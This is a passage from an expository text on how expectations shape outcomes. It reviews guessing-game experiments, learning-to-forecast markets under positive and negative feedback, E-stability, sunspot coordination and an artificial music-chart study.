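People with more mathematical training guess lower. In the samples that Camerer and colleagues collected, the average guess was 37.9 among chief executives, 32.5 among American high school students, 27.4 among people with economics doctorates, 24.3 among portfolio managers and 19.1 among game theorists. Several of these groups were small (there were only 20 chief executives), so the exact order means little. A guess can also be too low. Two thirds of the game theorists' average is about 13, so a game theorist who chose 0 would have done badly even against other game theorists.

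More time helps a little. Nagel and colleagues report that about 7 per cent of Spanish undergraduates with very limited knowledge of game theory chose the equilibrium when they had up to a week to answer. None of the German undergraduates who had five minutes did.

Higher stakes may also lead people to reason further. Camerer and colleagues compared two prize levels in a version of the game whose equilibrium was 72. The average guess was 54.8 when the stakes were $1 per person in each round and 61.0 when they were $4. But only 14 people played for the higher stakes, and their average guess was still well below 72.

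### When a higher average lowers the target

In the games described so far, a higher average raises the target. Angela Sutan and Marc Willinger reversed this by setting the target at 100 minus two thirds of the average. A player who expects high guesses should therefore guess low, as in the farming example. The equilibrium is 60, because two thirds of 60 is 40, and 100 − 40 = 60.

*Why do we guess better in negative feedback situations?* (2005) reports first-round guesses averaging 56.5 among 72 students in a game with an equilibrium of 60. In a second version, with a target of 100 minus a quarter of the average and an equilibrium of 80, the first guesses of 56 students averaged 78.0. These averages are much closer to equilibrium than Nagel's 36.7 was to 0. For the first version, however, this comparison overstates how well the students reasoned, because random guesses would average 50, which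 is already near 60.

A fairer test keeps the equilibrium the same and changes only the direction of feedback. Sutan and Willinger did this in *Guessing with negative feedback* (2009), where each player made a single guess in a group of eight. Both versions had an equilibrium of 60, and the target in the positive version was two thirds of the average plus 20. Guesses were closer to 60 under negative feedback, although the estimated depth of reasoning was the same. The difference must therefore come from how players' mistakes affected the target.

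Under level-k reasoning, players who take one, two and three steps in the positive version guess 53.3, 55.6 and 57.0. All three guesses are below 60, so their average is too. In the negative version they guess 66.7, 55.6 and 63.0. Each guess is as far from 60 as its counterpart in the positive version, but the guesses alternate above and below 60, so the errors partly cancel in the average.

In a cognitive hierarchy, individual guesses improve too, because players expect the cancellation. Hanaki and colleagues calculate the guesses for very large groups in which players take two steps of reasoning on average.

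| Steps | Positive feedback | Negative feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 (average) | 50 (average) |
| 1 | 53.3 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 54.8 | 59.3 |
| 3 | 55.5 | 59.8 |

Under negative feedback, a two-step player expects some guesses around 50 and others around 66.7. She expects these to average about 61, which makes her best guess close to 60, even though she doesn't expect anyone else to choose it. Under positive feedback, she expects everyone else to guess below 60, so she must also guess low to win. Hanaki and colleagues prove that the same contrast appears in large groups for any cognitive hierarchy in which every level is present.

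They then tested it on 1,432 students in groups of different sizes. In groups of five, the average distance from 60 was 28.3 under positive feedback and 18.4 under negative feedback. The difference was significant at every larger size they tried, up to 16, but not in groups of two, three or four. Negative feedback helped, but less than the model implies. A number picked at random from 0 to 100 would be about 26 away from 60 on average, so players in the positive version did no better than chance, and individual guesses in the negative version were still far off. Negative feedback corrects the average more reliably than it corrects each person's guess.

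A similar cancellation may explain the results of an experiment on starting businesses. Each player decides whether to enter a market with room for a fixed number of firms. Entering pays only if there are no more entrants than places, and staying out pays half as much for certain. Players can't communicate, yet the number who enter usually tracks the number of places closely. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who ran an early version, wrote that "to a psychologist, it looks like magic". Camerer and colleagues reproduce the pattern in a model whose players take only a few steps of reasoning, because those who think further enter where they expect others to leave room and stay out where they expect a crowd. The model also explains why too many people still enter small markets and too few enter large ones.

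### Does repetition bring people to the equilibrium anyway?

Defenders of the consistent answer can reply that first guesses matter little if people soon learn. In Nagel's four groups with the two-thirds target, the average guess started between 33 and 40 and fell to between 3 and 17 by the fourth round, though almost nobody chose 0 even then.

Nagel measured each guess against the previous round's average and found that the most common choice was about two steps below it in every round. The students' guesses fell because their reasoning started from a lower number each time, while the number of steps stayed much the same. Most changes also fitted a simple rule, in which players who had guessed above the target next chose a smaller fraction of the latest average than before, and those who had guessed below it chose a larger fraction.

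Learning of this kind leads to a stable fixed point, but there may be other consistent answers. Nagel ran three groups with a target of four thirds of the average. In this game, everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing 100. The slope is above 1 near 0, so any positive average pushes the next target higher. First guesses averaged 60.1, and by the fourth round 68 per cent of the students chose 100.

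With many real forecasts, people also get no second round. In the bank example, depositors who start at 50 per cent and reason two steps reach only 45 per cent, and the bank may fail before they can revise again. An election forecast has only one result, and by the next election the candidates and many of the voters are different.

Newcomers can make what others have learned less useful. Suppose a player has learned over several rounds to guess 8 and then joins a large group of beginners whose guesses average 37. The target is about 25, so the guess she has learned to make loses. If half the group are beginners and half are veterans guessing 8, the average is 22.5 and the target is 15, so the veterans do best by guessing higher than they have learned to. A market that keeps attracting new traders may therefore stay away from equilibrium even though every trader is learning.

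The direction of feedback affects how fast people learn as well as their first guess. In Sutan and Willinger's ten-round negative-feedback game, which had an equilibrium of 60, more than 82 per cent of the guesses from the fifth round onwards were between 58.7 and 61.1. In their small positive-feedback comparison, with 32 students and the same equilibrium, the groups moved towards 60 but were still below it in the tenth round.

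## The view that the direction of feedback decides

Economists at the University of Amsterdam ran markets for 50 periods, compared with Sutan and Willinger's ten rounds, and found a larger difference between positive and negative feedback. In their account, people forecast by simple rules of thumb and keep the ones that work, and the direction of feedback determines which ones work.

### Two markets with the same fixed point

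The evidence comes from learning-to-forecast experiments, laboratory markets in which participants only forecast the price. A computer then makes the trades that their forecasts would justify, and these trades set the price.

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, compared two such markets. Each had six participants, who forecast the price for 50 periods. In one market they advised importers, who bring in more of a product when they expect a high price, and so push the price down. In the other they advised traders, who buy more when they expect a high price, and so push it up. If A is the average of the six forecasts, the price is

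(20/21)(123 − A) under negative feedback,

(20/21)(A + 3) under positive feedback,

plus a small random shock with a standard deviation of 0.5. Both markets have a single fixed point at 60. The slope of the reaction function is about −0.95 in the first and +0.95 in the second, so the two markets differ only in the sign.

A perfect forecast earned half a euro. The payment fell with the square of the error and reached zero at an error of 7. Participants saw past prices and their own past forecasts, but not each other's forecasts. The instructions described the market in words, including how higher forecasts affected supply or demand, but did not give the equation.

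In all six negative-feedback markets, the price swung widely for a few periods and then settled near 60. None of the seven positive-feedback markets settled there. In four, the price rose and fell in slow waves, and in the other three it became fairly steady at the wrong level. *Evolutionary selection of expectations in positive and negative feedback markets* (Anufriev, Hommes and Philipse, 2010) gives the standard deviation of the price in each group, leaving out the early periods.

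| Feedback | Periods left out | Standard deviation of the price, by group |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | first 5 | 0.57, 0.63, 0.84, 0.93, 1.55, 2.97 |
| Positive | first 20 | 0.80, 0.82, 0.89, 2.63, 3.35, 5.96, 7.01 |

The two highest figures for negative feedback come from groups in which one participant occasionally made a wild forecast. The three lowest for positive feedback come from the groups whose prices were steady at the wrong level. A working-paper version, *Price Stability and Volatility in Markets with Positive and Negative Expectations Feedback* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2006), reports that prices were significantly closer to 60 under negative feedback than under positive feedback in 44 of the 48 periods from the third onwards.

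Participants under positive feedback nevertheless agreed with each other sooner. *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2004), the first report on the experiment, states that most members of every group first came within 5 per cent of the market price in the fourth period under positive feedback and in the eighth under negative feedback. *Market Psychology, Animal Spirits and Reflexivity* (Hommes, 2013) describes one positive-feedback group that agreed on a price of about 30 within two or three periods.

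### Why a wrong price can last

Suppose all six participants forecast 40. Under positive feedback the price is then 40.95, so everyone is nearly right and earns 49 cents out of a possible 50. Under negative feedback the price is 79.05 and nobody earns anything. If a group agrees on any wrong price, its forecast error is 41 times as large under negative feedback as under positive feedback.

Hommes (2025), in *Adaptive Heuristics in Macroeconomics*, calls the forecasts in the positive market "almost self-fulfilling". If the slope were exactly 1 and the line still passed through the same fixed point, any price that all participants forecast would come true. With a slope of 0.95, agreeing on the wrong price produces only a small forecast error, so participants get little warning that the price is wrong.

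Someone who knew that the fixed point was 60 would have trouble profiting from it. If she forecasts 60 while the other five forecast 54, the price under positive feedback, which rewards people for staying near the majority, is 55.2. She earns 27 cents and the others earn 48 cents each. With the same forecasts under negative feedback, which rewards people for leaving the majority, the price is 64.8, so she still earns 27 cents but the others earn nothing.

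This also limits Muth's defence of rational expectations. Muth argued that individual mistakes matter little to a market unless they are strongly correlated. Under positive feedback, participants made similar mistakes without communicating, because they all saw the same price history and had a reason to keep their forecasts close to it.

### What trend-following does in each market

Near-misses explain why a wrong price can last, but not why prices move in waves. The size of the slope can't be the reason, because it is the same in both markets. If everyone repeats the last price, the distance from 60 shrinks by about 5 per cent each period in both markets and halves in about 14 periods.

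The markets behave very differently if everyone follows the trend. Suppose the last two prices were 50 and 52, and everyone expects the price to change by the same amount again. They all forecast 54. The table shows what happens next, ignoring the random shocks.

| Period | Forecast, positive | Price, positive | Forecast, negative | Price, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 54.0 | 65.7 |
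| 4 | 56.6 | 56.7 | 79.4 | 41.5 |
| 5 | 59.2 | 59.2 | 17.3 | 100.7 |

Under positive feedback, trend-followers' forecasts are never off by more than 0.3, and in the next period they push the price past 60, to 61.6. Under negative feedback, their errors are 12, 38 and 83, and from period 4 onwards they forecast less accurately than someone who just repeats the last price.

A short calculation shows where each path leads. Let x be the distance of the price from 60 and s the slope. Full trend-following means that

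x(t) = s[2x(t−1) − x(t−2)].

The solutions are built from powers of the numbers r that satisfy r² = s(2r − 1). For s = 20/21, both values of r are complex, with size √(20/21), or about 0.976, so the solutions oscillate. Each cycle lasts about 29 periods. The oscillations shrink by 2.4 per cent a period, so they lose only about half their height over each cycle. For s = −20/21, the two values of r are 0.41 and −2.32. The second soon dominates, so the distance from 60 changes sign and more than doubles every period.

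Even mild trend-following destabilizes a negative-feedback market. Anufriev and colleagues consider a rule that forecasts the next price by adding γ times the last price change to the last price. If everyone uses this rule with a positive γ, the negative-feedback market converges only if γ is below 0.025, while the positive-feedback market converges for any γ below 1.05.

The participants' forecasts fit this explanation. Heemeijer and his co-authors could describe 40 of the 78 participants by a simple rule that combined the last price, the participant's last forecast, the fixed point and the last price change (weighted by γ). Under positive feedback, 15 of the 21 participants in this group extrapolated the last change, with γ between 0.28 and 0.97. Under negative feedback, only 3 of 19 responded to it significantly. Two of them expected the price to reverse, and the third had a γ of 0.06.

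All the estimated values for positive feedback are below 1.05, so the waves should eventually die out, although random shocks can keep them going. Heemeijer and colleagues thought that their positive-feedback markets might well have converged with more periods. So positive feedback may only delay the consistent answer when there is a single fixed point and the slope is below 1, though 50 periods is a long delay for a forecast that people use to make decisions.

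### How people come to use different rules

The participants did not start with different habits, since the experimenters assigned them to groups at random. Something in the markets must have taught them different rules. Mikhail Anufriev and Cars Hommes describe this process with a heuristic switching model, in which people try several rules and move towards those with smaller recent errors. Hommes (2011), in *The heterogeneous expectations hypothesis*, applies a version with four rules to the two markets:

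- Adaptive: 65 per cent of the last price plus 35 per cent of the rule's own last forecast.
- Weak trend: the last price plus 0.4 times the last change.
- Strong trend: the last price plus 1.3 times the last change.
- Anchor and adjustment: the midpoint between the last price and the average of all past prices, plus the last change.

Each rule i has a score, which is minus its latest squared error plus 0.7 times its previous score:

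U(i, t) = −[error(i, t)]² + 0.7U(i, t−1).

The share of people who use the rule in the next period is

n(i, t+1) = 0.9n(i, t) + 0.1e^(0.4U(i, t)) / Σ e^(0.4U(j, t)),

where the sum covers all four rules. So nine tenths of people keep their current rule each period, and the remaining tenth divide themselves among the rules according to the scores. Suppose one rule has just missed by 0.3 and another by 2.3, with equal scores before that. The people who reconsider then favour the more accurate rule by about eight to one.

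Each of the four rules starts with a quarter of the market. In the negative-feedback group that Hommes examines, the adaptive rule reaches a share of more than 90 per cent within 20 periods, and the price converges. In the positive-feedback group, the strong trend rule reaches more than 75 per cent after 15 periods. It makes its largest mistakes when the price changes direction, so people then gradually switch to the weak trend rule.

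Trend-following creates the trends that make it accurate under positive feedback, but under negative feedback it creates violent swings that it can't predict, and people abandon it. Once the price is steady, all rules give nearly the same forecast, so trend-following is almost as accurate as the others. In a simpler model with one adaptive rule and one trend rule, Anufriev and colleagues find that trend-followers then return to about 20 per cent of a negative-feedback market. The price alternates between about 59.7 and 60.3, where the adaptive rule is just accurate enough to keep the larger share.

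The simpler model also reproduces an effect of the starting price. Prices moved in strong waves in both positive-feedback groups whose first price was more than 20 away from 60. The three groups with steady prices had all started within 20 of 60. In a market with one fixed point, the starting price affects the path to that point and how long the price takes to get there. In a market with several, it may also affect which one the price settles at.

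A good fit is weaker evidence here because Anufriev and Hommes took the rules from forecasts in these and similar experiments, and chose the other parameters by trial and error. Two later studies that Hommes describes in his 2025 paper are tougher tests. In the first, Bao and co-authors (2012) ran eight markets with each type of feedback and moved the fixed point without warning, from 56 to 41 and later to 62. Prices quickly reached each new level under negative feedback, but under positive feedback they moved towards it slowly and then overshot by a wide margin.

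In the second study, Anufriev and co-authors (2019) had simulated forecasters learn the weights. Each forecaster kept a list of 20 rules, copied the more accurate ones, changed some at random and discarded changes that would have been less accurate. Under negative feedback, the forecasters averaged the last price and their own last forecast, and did not extrapolate the trend. Under positive feedback, they started from roughly the last price and added about 0.9 times the last price change. The difference therefore does not depend on a list of rules chosen in advance.

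### Bubbles

The waves described so far were modest. Positive feedback can also produce bubbles, in which the price rises far above the asset's fundamental value and then collapses.

Hommes and other colleagues published an earlier experiment in 2005. The asset paid an average dividend of 3 and the interest rate was 5 per cent, so its fundamental value was 3/0.05 = 60. The market also included robot traders that always forecast 60, and their share of it grew, up to a quarter, as the price moved away from 60. Of the seven groups Hommes describes, two had prices that approached 60 slowly, two had prices that oscillated throughout, two had large but shrinking price swings, and one was hard to classify.

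Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues removed the robots in *Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments* (2008). The fundamental value was again 60, but prices formed bubbles in five of the six groups. Without the robots, nothing pulled the price back when the participants' forecasts reinforced one another.

Participants in these markets also had to forecast further ahead. The price in each period depended on their forecasts of the next period's price, which they made before they knew the current price. Someone who expects the whole trend to continue must therefore add the last change to the last known price twice. If everyone did this, with the same slope of 20/21, the distance from 60 would eventually grow by about 80 per cent a period instead of shrinking in waves. Such growth cannot last for ever, but it shows how an ordinary belief about a trend can produce a bubble.

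Large bubbles occurred even in groups of about 100, which Hommes, Kopányi-Peuker and Sonnemans formed by connecting two laboratories in *Bubbles, crashes and information contagion in large-group asset market experiments* (2021). They were testing whether bubbles in groups of six might arise because one or two excitable people carry the rest along. In the small-trader theorem of Oesterheld and colleagues, dividing a market among many forecasters removes each one's reason to steer the outcome, but this does not prevent a bubble when forecasters are trying to be accurate and all follow the same trend.

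### The strength of the feedback

The guessing game with a target of two thirds of the average also has positive feedback, yet players' guesses move steadily towards 0 when the game is repeated. So positive feedback alone doesn't prevent convergence.

Players in the guessing game know the rule and compete for a single prize, while forecasters in the Amsterdam markets do not know the equation and earn money for their own accuracy. The slope is also lower in the guessing game, at 0.67 compared with 0.95 in the markets. Sonnemans and Tuinstra (2010), in *Positive expectations feedback experiments and number guessing games as models of financial markets*, ran new experiments to test which of these differences explained the results. They concluded that the strength of the feedback was essential.

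The arithmetic supports them. With a slope of two thirds, forecasters who repeat the last outcome close a third of their distance from the fixed point each round, compared with a twentieth in the Amsterdam markets. Full trend-following still produces waves, but they shrink by 18 per cent a round rather than 2.4 per cent. A group that agrees on a number 20 away from the fixed point misses by 6.7, compared with about 1 in the Amsterdam markets, so its members soon notice that something is wrong.

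Recent work finds instability at weaker feedback than most learning theories predict. For a single price, those theories usually predict convergence if the slope is between −1 and 1. For several linked variables, they apply a corresponding condition to the whole system of feedbacks. Hennequin and co-authors (2025), whose results Hommes summarises, ran learning-to-forecast experiments with more than one variable and found instability in systems that met this condition. They then fitted a switching model to the experiments to map where instability should occur. The map includes a region of strong positive feedback just inside the theoretical limit, where people's trend-following amplifies disturbances. The map's exact boundaries depend on the fitted model.

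Negative feedback can also be too strong for prices to settle. Hommes and co-authors (2007) ran farming-type markets and varied how strongly producers responded to expected prices. With a slope of about −0.95, prices settled near the fixed point after some ten periods. With a much steeper slope, the average price was still close to the fixed point, but individual prices swung widely and irregularly until the end. Hommes reports that participants in the steep market disagreed at least three times as much as those in the stable one.

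Neither simple trend-following nor repeating the last price can explain the steep market. If everyone had repeated the last price, the market would have alternated regularly between a high and a low price. The actual prices still swung, but they had no pattern of this sort left to exploit. Participants had evidently noticed that kind of pattern and stopped acting on it, which removed the predictable errors.

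### Adaptive and eductive learning

Steep negative feedback is useful for comparing eductive reasoning with adaptive learning, in which people adjust their forecasts to past prices. Eductive reasoning requires a slope between −1 and 1, while some forms of adaptive learning can succeed with a slope well below −1.

Eductive reasoning failed for the farmers when an expected price of p led to a harvest price of 150 − 1.5p, but they can still approach the equilibrium price of 60, without knowing the equation, by forecasting the average of past prices. Suppose the last price was 70 and they average all prices from that one on. Their first forecast of 70 produces a price of 45. The average is now 57.5, which produces 63.75, and the next average of 59.6 produces 60.6. If they had forecast the last price each time instead, the price swings would have kept growing.

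*Adaptive versus Eductive Learning* (Bao and Duffy, 2016) reports an experiment in which the adaptive and eductive theories predicted convergence under different conditions. The adaptive theory better predicted whether a market would converge. The paths to the fixed point looked like a mixture of the two, so some participants probably reasoned ahead.

The irregular swings in the steep markets of 2007 are a reason not to read too much into this. Averaging all past prices would have calmed those markets, but the participants did not do it consistently enough. Neither theory predicts the waves in the positive-feedback market of Heemeijer and his co-authors. The market's slope of 0.95 satisfies the eductive condition, and Anufriev and colleagues point out that standard models of adaptive learning also predict convergence to 60. The waves require people to extrapolate.

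### Looking further ahead

Keynes complained that speculators cared too much about the near future. If short-term trends make a market unstable, asking people to forecast further ahead might make it more stable. Evans, Hommes and colleagues tested this in *Are long-horizon expectations (de-)stabilizing?* (2022).

Their asset was a chicken that laid a fixed number of eggs each period, and participants could eat the eggs or exchange them for more chickens. Each period, bird flu had a 5 per cent chance of killing all the chickens and ending the market. The fundamental value of a chicken was therefore 19 times the number of eggs it laid per period. Each group had ten members. Short-horizon forecasters predicted the next period's price, and long-horizon forecasters predicted the average price over the next ten periods. A computer used these forecasts to trade on the participants' behalf.

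In theory, a long planning horizon weakens the feedback. When the forecast average price rises, someone who plans over ten periods changes today's demand less than someone who plans for one. The table gives the combined slope if everyone makes the same forecast.

| Short-horizon forecasters | Long-horizon forecasters | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.75 |

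Replacing three of the ten short-horizon forecasters achieves nearly half the reduction that replacing all ten would. If everyone repeats the last price, the distance from the fixed point shrinks by 14 per cent each period with a slope of 0.86, almost three times as much as with a slope of 0.95.

Evans and colleagues ran six groups of each kind, with 240 participants in total. Prices departed far from the fundamental value, often for long periods, in markets with only short-horizon forecasters, but moved towards it in markets with only long-horizon forecasters. The researchers found that a modest share of long-horizon forecasters was enough to produce convergence. The smallest share they tried was three in ten.

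The weaker slope is only part of their explanation. People who forecast ten periods ahead also disagreed more with each other, which made it harder for the group to follow one trend. This disagreement helped the market reach the right price, whereas the positive-feedback groups had quickly agreed on a wrong one.

The experiment cannot fully separate these two effects, because every change of horizon also changed the slope. The long-horizon forecasts helped because they determined how people traded, so the result does not show that forecasting further ahead always helps. A ten-year price forecast that nobody acts on would leave the reaction function unchanged.

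Policy can also weaken positive feedback. In an experiment by Assenza and co-authors (2021), participants forecast inflation and output in a simulated economy where higher expected inflation raised actual inflation. A simulated central bank raised interest rates when inflation exceeded its target. According to Hommes, the economy was unstable in most groups when the bank raised rates by 1 or 1.005 percentage points for each point of excess inflation. At 1.015, inflation fluctuated around the target, and at 1.5, it settled at the target. The bank's response added negative feedback, and participants moved from trend-following to adaptive rules.

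### The objection that participants did not know the equation

Nobody told the forecasters in the Amsterdam markets how their forecasts determined the price. A defender of rational expectations can fairly argue that they could not have worked out the fixed point, so their failure to reach it is weak evidence about people who understand their situation.

Heemeijer and colleagues withheld the details because they feared that participants who saw the supply and demand curves would focus on the point where the curves crossed, and that the resulting behaviour would have no practical relevance. In most real markets, nobody knows the equation either. But withholding the details means that the experiment tests learning from experience rather than eductive reasoning.

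Ignorance alone cannot explain the contrast, however, because participants under negative feedback knew just as little and still found 60.

Evidence also comes from markets where people had more information. In the 2005 experiment, participants knew the average dividend and the interest rate, and could have divided the first by the second to get the fundamental price of 60. Hommes reports that they did not learn to forecast it. In the chicken markets, participants knew the number of eggs and the chance of bird flu, which was enough to calculate the fundamental value, but the short-horizon groups still departed from it for long periods. Sutan and Willinger's players knew the exact rule, and they too did better under negative feedback, though their game was shorter and its feedback weaker.

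As the example of the lone participant showed, someone can know the fixed point and still have no reason to forecast it. But if an experimenter announced the equation to the whole group and everyone forecast 60 from the start, the price would stay close to 60, as they predicted. The objection is therefore strongest under positive feedback, where shared knowledge could create agreement that private knowledge does not. Experimenters have not settled how long this agreement would survive a few wild forecasts or a real change in the fundamental value. For now, the results apply best to forecasters who must learn from the record. These include most people who trade assets and, in experiments described later, language models placed in the same markets.

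## The view that history and shared signals pick the outcome

The Amsterdam markets with positive feedback had a single fixed point, so groups that settled anywhere else were at least slightly wrong. In the bank example, forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent are both exactly right. The feedback is positive around both, so its direction can't explain which forecast readers end up with.

According to a fourth view, history explains which fixed point people reach. They start from what they have already seen and adjust gradually, so they reach the stable fixed point on their side of the unstable one. A signal that everybody sees can also move them from one fixed point to another, even if it is otherwise unrelated to the outcome.

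### Which fixed points people can learn

The economists George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja made part of this view precise with a condition called E-stability, short for expectational stability. A fixed point is E-stable if people who learn gradually from their mistakes return to it after a small disturbance. Suppose they correct a fraction γ of their latest error each time:

new forecast = old forecast + γ × (outcome − old forecast).

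If the reaction function has slope s at the fixed point, each revision multiplies the forecast's distance from that point by about 1 + γ(s − 1). When γ is small, the distance shrinks if s is below 1 and grows if s is above 1, so a fixed point is E-stable if its slope is below 1. This includes fixed points with steep negative feedback, because small enough corrections damp the swings.

Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna (2018), in *Are Sunspots Learnable?*, built a laboratory economy with three fixed points. Its firms are more productive when other firms employ more people. If every firm expects the others to employ N workers on average, each firm hires

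- 6.25 workers if N is at most 11.5,
- (N − 9)² workers if N is between 11.5 and 13,
- 16 workers if N is at least 13.

The fixed points are 6.25, about 12.54 and 16. The function is flat at the two outer points, but its slope at the middle one is about 7. If firms expect 12.4, they hire 11.6 and their forecasts fall, whereas if they expect 12.7, they hire 13.7 and their forecasts rise. Learning therefore leads to 6.25 or 16, depending on where it starts, just as corrections to the bank forecast lead to 10 or 90 per cent.

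### Two rates of inflation

Marimon and Sunder (1993), in *Indeterminacy of Equilibria in a Hyperinflationary World*, studied laboratory economies in which a government covered a fixed deficit by printing money. These economies had two steady rates of inflation because inflation works like a tax on money, and a government can raise the same sum by taxing large holdings lightly or small holdings heavily.

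Some made-up numbers show how learning treats the two rates differently. Suppose people hold money worth 3 − g, where g is the factor by which they expect prices to multiply each period, and the government needs to raise 0.5. If people expect inflation of 50 per cent (g = 1.5), they hold 1.5. Inflation at that rate takes a third of the money's value, which gives the government its 0.5. If they expect 100 per cent, they hold only 1, but inflation takes half of it, so the government again gets 0.5. For any other steady expectation, prices multiply by

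(3 − g)/(2.5 − g),

which differs from g. Expecting 90 per cent inflation produces 83 per cent, expecting 83 produces 75, and further corrections lead down to 50. Expecting 110 per cent produces 125, and expecting 125 produces 200, at which point nobody wants to hold money. The slope is 0.5 at the low rate and 2 at the high rate, so only the low rate is E-stable.

With perfect foresight, inflation in the same example can instead rise from 60 per cent to 62.5, then 65, then 69, and so on towards 100, with everybody's forecast correct at every step. Such a path exists from any starting rate between 50 and 100 per cent. Rational expectations therefore allow many outcomes here, whereas gradual learning predicts one.

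Marimon and Sunder did not observe any of these moving paths. Inflation tended to settle close to the low steady rate, or somewhat below it, as adaptive learning predicts. But simple learning models missed the uncertainty and biases in the data. *Experiments on Expectations in Macroeconomics and Finance* (Assenza, Bao and colleagues, 2014) traces the learning-to-forecast design to this paper and others Marimon and Sunder wrote around the same time.

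An economy can also have a continuous range of fixed points. The simulated economy with a central bank has such a range if the bank raises interest rates by exactly one point for each point of inflation. In *Managing Self-organization of Expectations through Monetary Policy*, Assenza, Heemeijer and colleagues (2014) found that inflation could then settle at an arbitrary level or spiral away, depending on how the group's forecasts happened to develop.

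### How far people move at each step

E-stability assumes small corrections, so people who respond fully to the latest outcome can miss a fixed point that gradual learners would find. Suppose players choose numbers from 0 to 1 and earn most by matching a target of 3.5m(1 − m), where m is the group's middle choice. The fixed points are 0, where the target's slope is 3.5, and about 0.71, where it is −1.5. If m starts at 0.6 and everyone matches the latest target, m moves to 0.84, 0.47, 0.87 and 0.39, and never settles. If everyone instead moves halfway to the target, m reaches 0.72 in one round and 0.71 in the next.

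*Selection Dynamics, Asymptotic Stability, and Adaptive Behavior* (Van Huyck, Cook and Battalio, 1994) reports an experiment designed to compare two rules for how players adapt in a coordination game, where each player's best choice depends on what the others choose. Players following the "myopic best-response" rule choose whatever would have been best last time, while those following the "inertial" rule change their behaviour more slowly. The inertial rule predicted more accurately where the groups ended up.

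That result favours the kind of learning that E-stability assumes, but people do not always adjust slowly enough, as in the steep farming markets of 2007.

### Meaningless announcements

Suppose a newspaper tosses a coin to decide whether to print its masthead in red or blue. If readers expect a 90 per cent chance of a bank run on red days and a 10 per cent chance on blue days, both expectations are correct. Economists call a signal like the masthead's colour a sunspot. It has no bearing on the bank but decides the outcome because people coordinate on it.

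People can learn such a pattern by keeping a separate forecast for each colour. Arifovic and colleagues explain that the pattern is E-stable if both fixed points it connects are E-stable. But readers who begin with similar forecasts for red and blue days will settle at a single fixed point and ignore the colour, so the signal has an effect only if people already expect it to.

In *Expectationally Driven Market Volatility*, Marimon, Spear and Sunder (1993) had to train participants to expect prices to follow a shared signal. Their economy had one steady price and also a cycle in which the price alternated between two values. A coloured square blinking on participants' screens was not enough to start a cycle. The experimenters then secretly varied the number of people in each generation of traders, so that prices rose and fell with the colour. When they held the number constant again and left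 the square blinking, prices kept cycling. However, the swings were smaller than in training, and Arifovic and colleagues note that they tended to fade towards the end.

In *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, Duffy and Fisher (2005) reported what they call the first direct evidence of sunspot equilibria. They made buyers' valuations and sellers' costs depend on the median price, so either a high or a low price could sustain itself. Some traders earned more at the high price and others at the low one. Public announcements could move the market between the two, but traders needed to agree on what the words meant, and changes in wording affected the result.

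The trading rules also affected whether prices followed the announcements. In a closed call market, traders submit bids and offers without seeing anyone else's, and all trades take place at one price. Prices followed the announcements in every call market session. In a double auction, traders see bids and offers as they arrive, and prices followed the announcements in fewer than half of the sessions. Duffy and Fisher connect the difference to the flow of information. Call market traders have little besides the announcement to go on, while double auction traders soon see what others are willing to pay.

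### Following a signal at a cost

In Duffy and Fisher's markets, neither price was better for everyone. Arifovic and colleagues ran a harder test in their employment economy, where each firm earns 8 per period if all firms hire 16 workers but only 3.125 if all hire 6.25. A group that ignored the announcements and always expected high employment would earn the most.

The experiment had 12 sessions of 50 periods, with six participants per session. Each participant forecast the average employment of the other firms, and a computer hired the number of workers that the forecast justified. At the start of every period, the screen showed a forecast of either high or low employment. Participants read in the instructions that these announcements were random and that the experimenter knew no better than they did what would happen.

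Before the session, participants went through three practice periods of high employment and three of low employment, each with a matching announcement. They did not know that the experimenters had fixed the other firms' employment in these periods. Half the groups then earned money according to their firms' profits, and the other half according to the accuracy of their forecasts.

| Participants paid for | Sessions that followed the announcements | Ended near high employment | Ended near low employment |
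|---|---|---|---|
| Profits | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Accurate forecasts | 5 | 0 | 1 |

Over a long session, the random process would announce high employment about 60 per cent of the time. A firm in a group that followed every announcement would earn about 6.05 per period, roughly a quarter less than at permanently high employment. Even so, four of the six groups paid for profits followed the announcements fairly closely. The choice of fixed point did not affect earnings for participants paid for accuracy, and their forecasts were closer to the announced equilibrium than those of the groups paid for profits.

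Groups found it harder to move up than down. If five of the six firms hire 16 workers, each of the five earns 8, and the sixth would earn more by joining them. If only four hire 16, those four earn 4.4 each, while the two that hire 6.25 earn about 6.9. Two pessimistic firms are therefore enough to make hiring 16 less profitable than hiring 6.25. In the profit session that ended near low employment, only two or three participants chose high values during a run of ten high announcements, and eventually everyone chose low ones.

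The practice periods gave participants the expectations that the theory requires. These sessions are therefore good evidence that a shared signal can keep people moving between fixed points, but weaker evidence that people will start following a signal without training. Arifovic and colleagues describe an experiment by Fehr and co-authors (2018) that used no such training. Pairs of players each chose a number from 0 to 100 and earned more the closer their numbers were. Players coordinated on a random public number when the public signals were easy to combine. When players also received private signals, some followed those instead, and coordination suffered. A number is an obvious suggestion in a game about choosing numbers, but people need past experience with a blinking square to know how to respond to it.

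### The inverted music chart

A popularity chart, unlike a sunspot, usually contains some information about quality. It can also mislead, since people who trust it add to the popularity of whatever is already at the top.

In *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw no download counts. The rest joined one of eight separate "worlds" and saw how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Stronger social influence made success more unequal and less predictable. The best songs rarely did badly, but a song's quality only partly determined how well it did.

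In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), two of the researchers, Salganik and Watts, report a similar experiment with 12,207 participants. After a start-up period, they inverted the download counts in two worlds, so that the most popular song appeared at the bottom of the chart with the fewest downloads and the least popular one appeared at the top with the most. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered, so the inverted ranking did not survive as a whole. Participants also downloaded fewer songs in total, perhaps because the chart led them to songs they didn't like.

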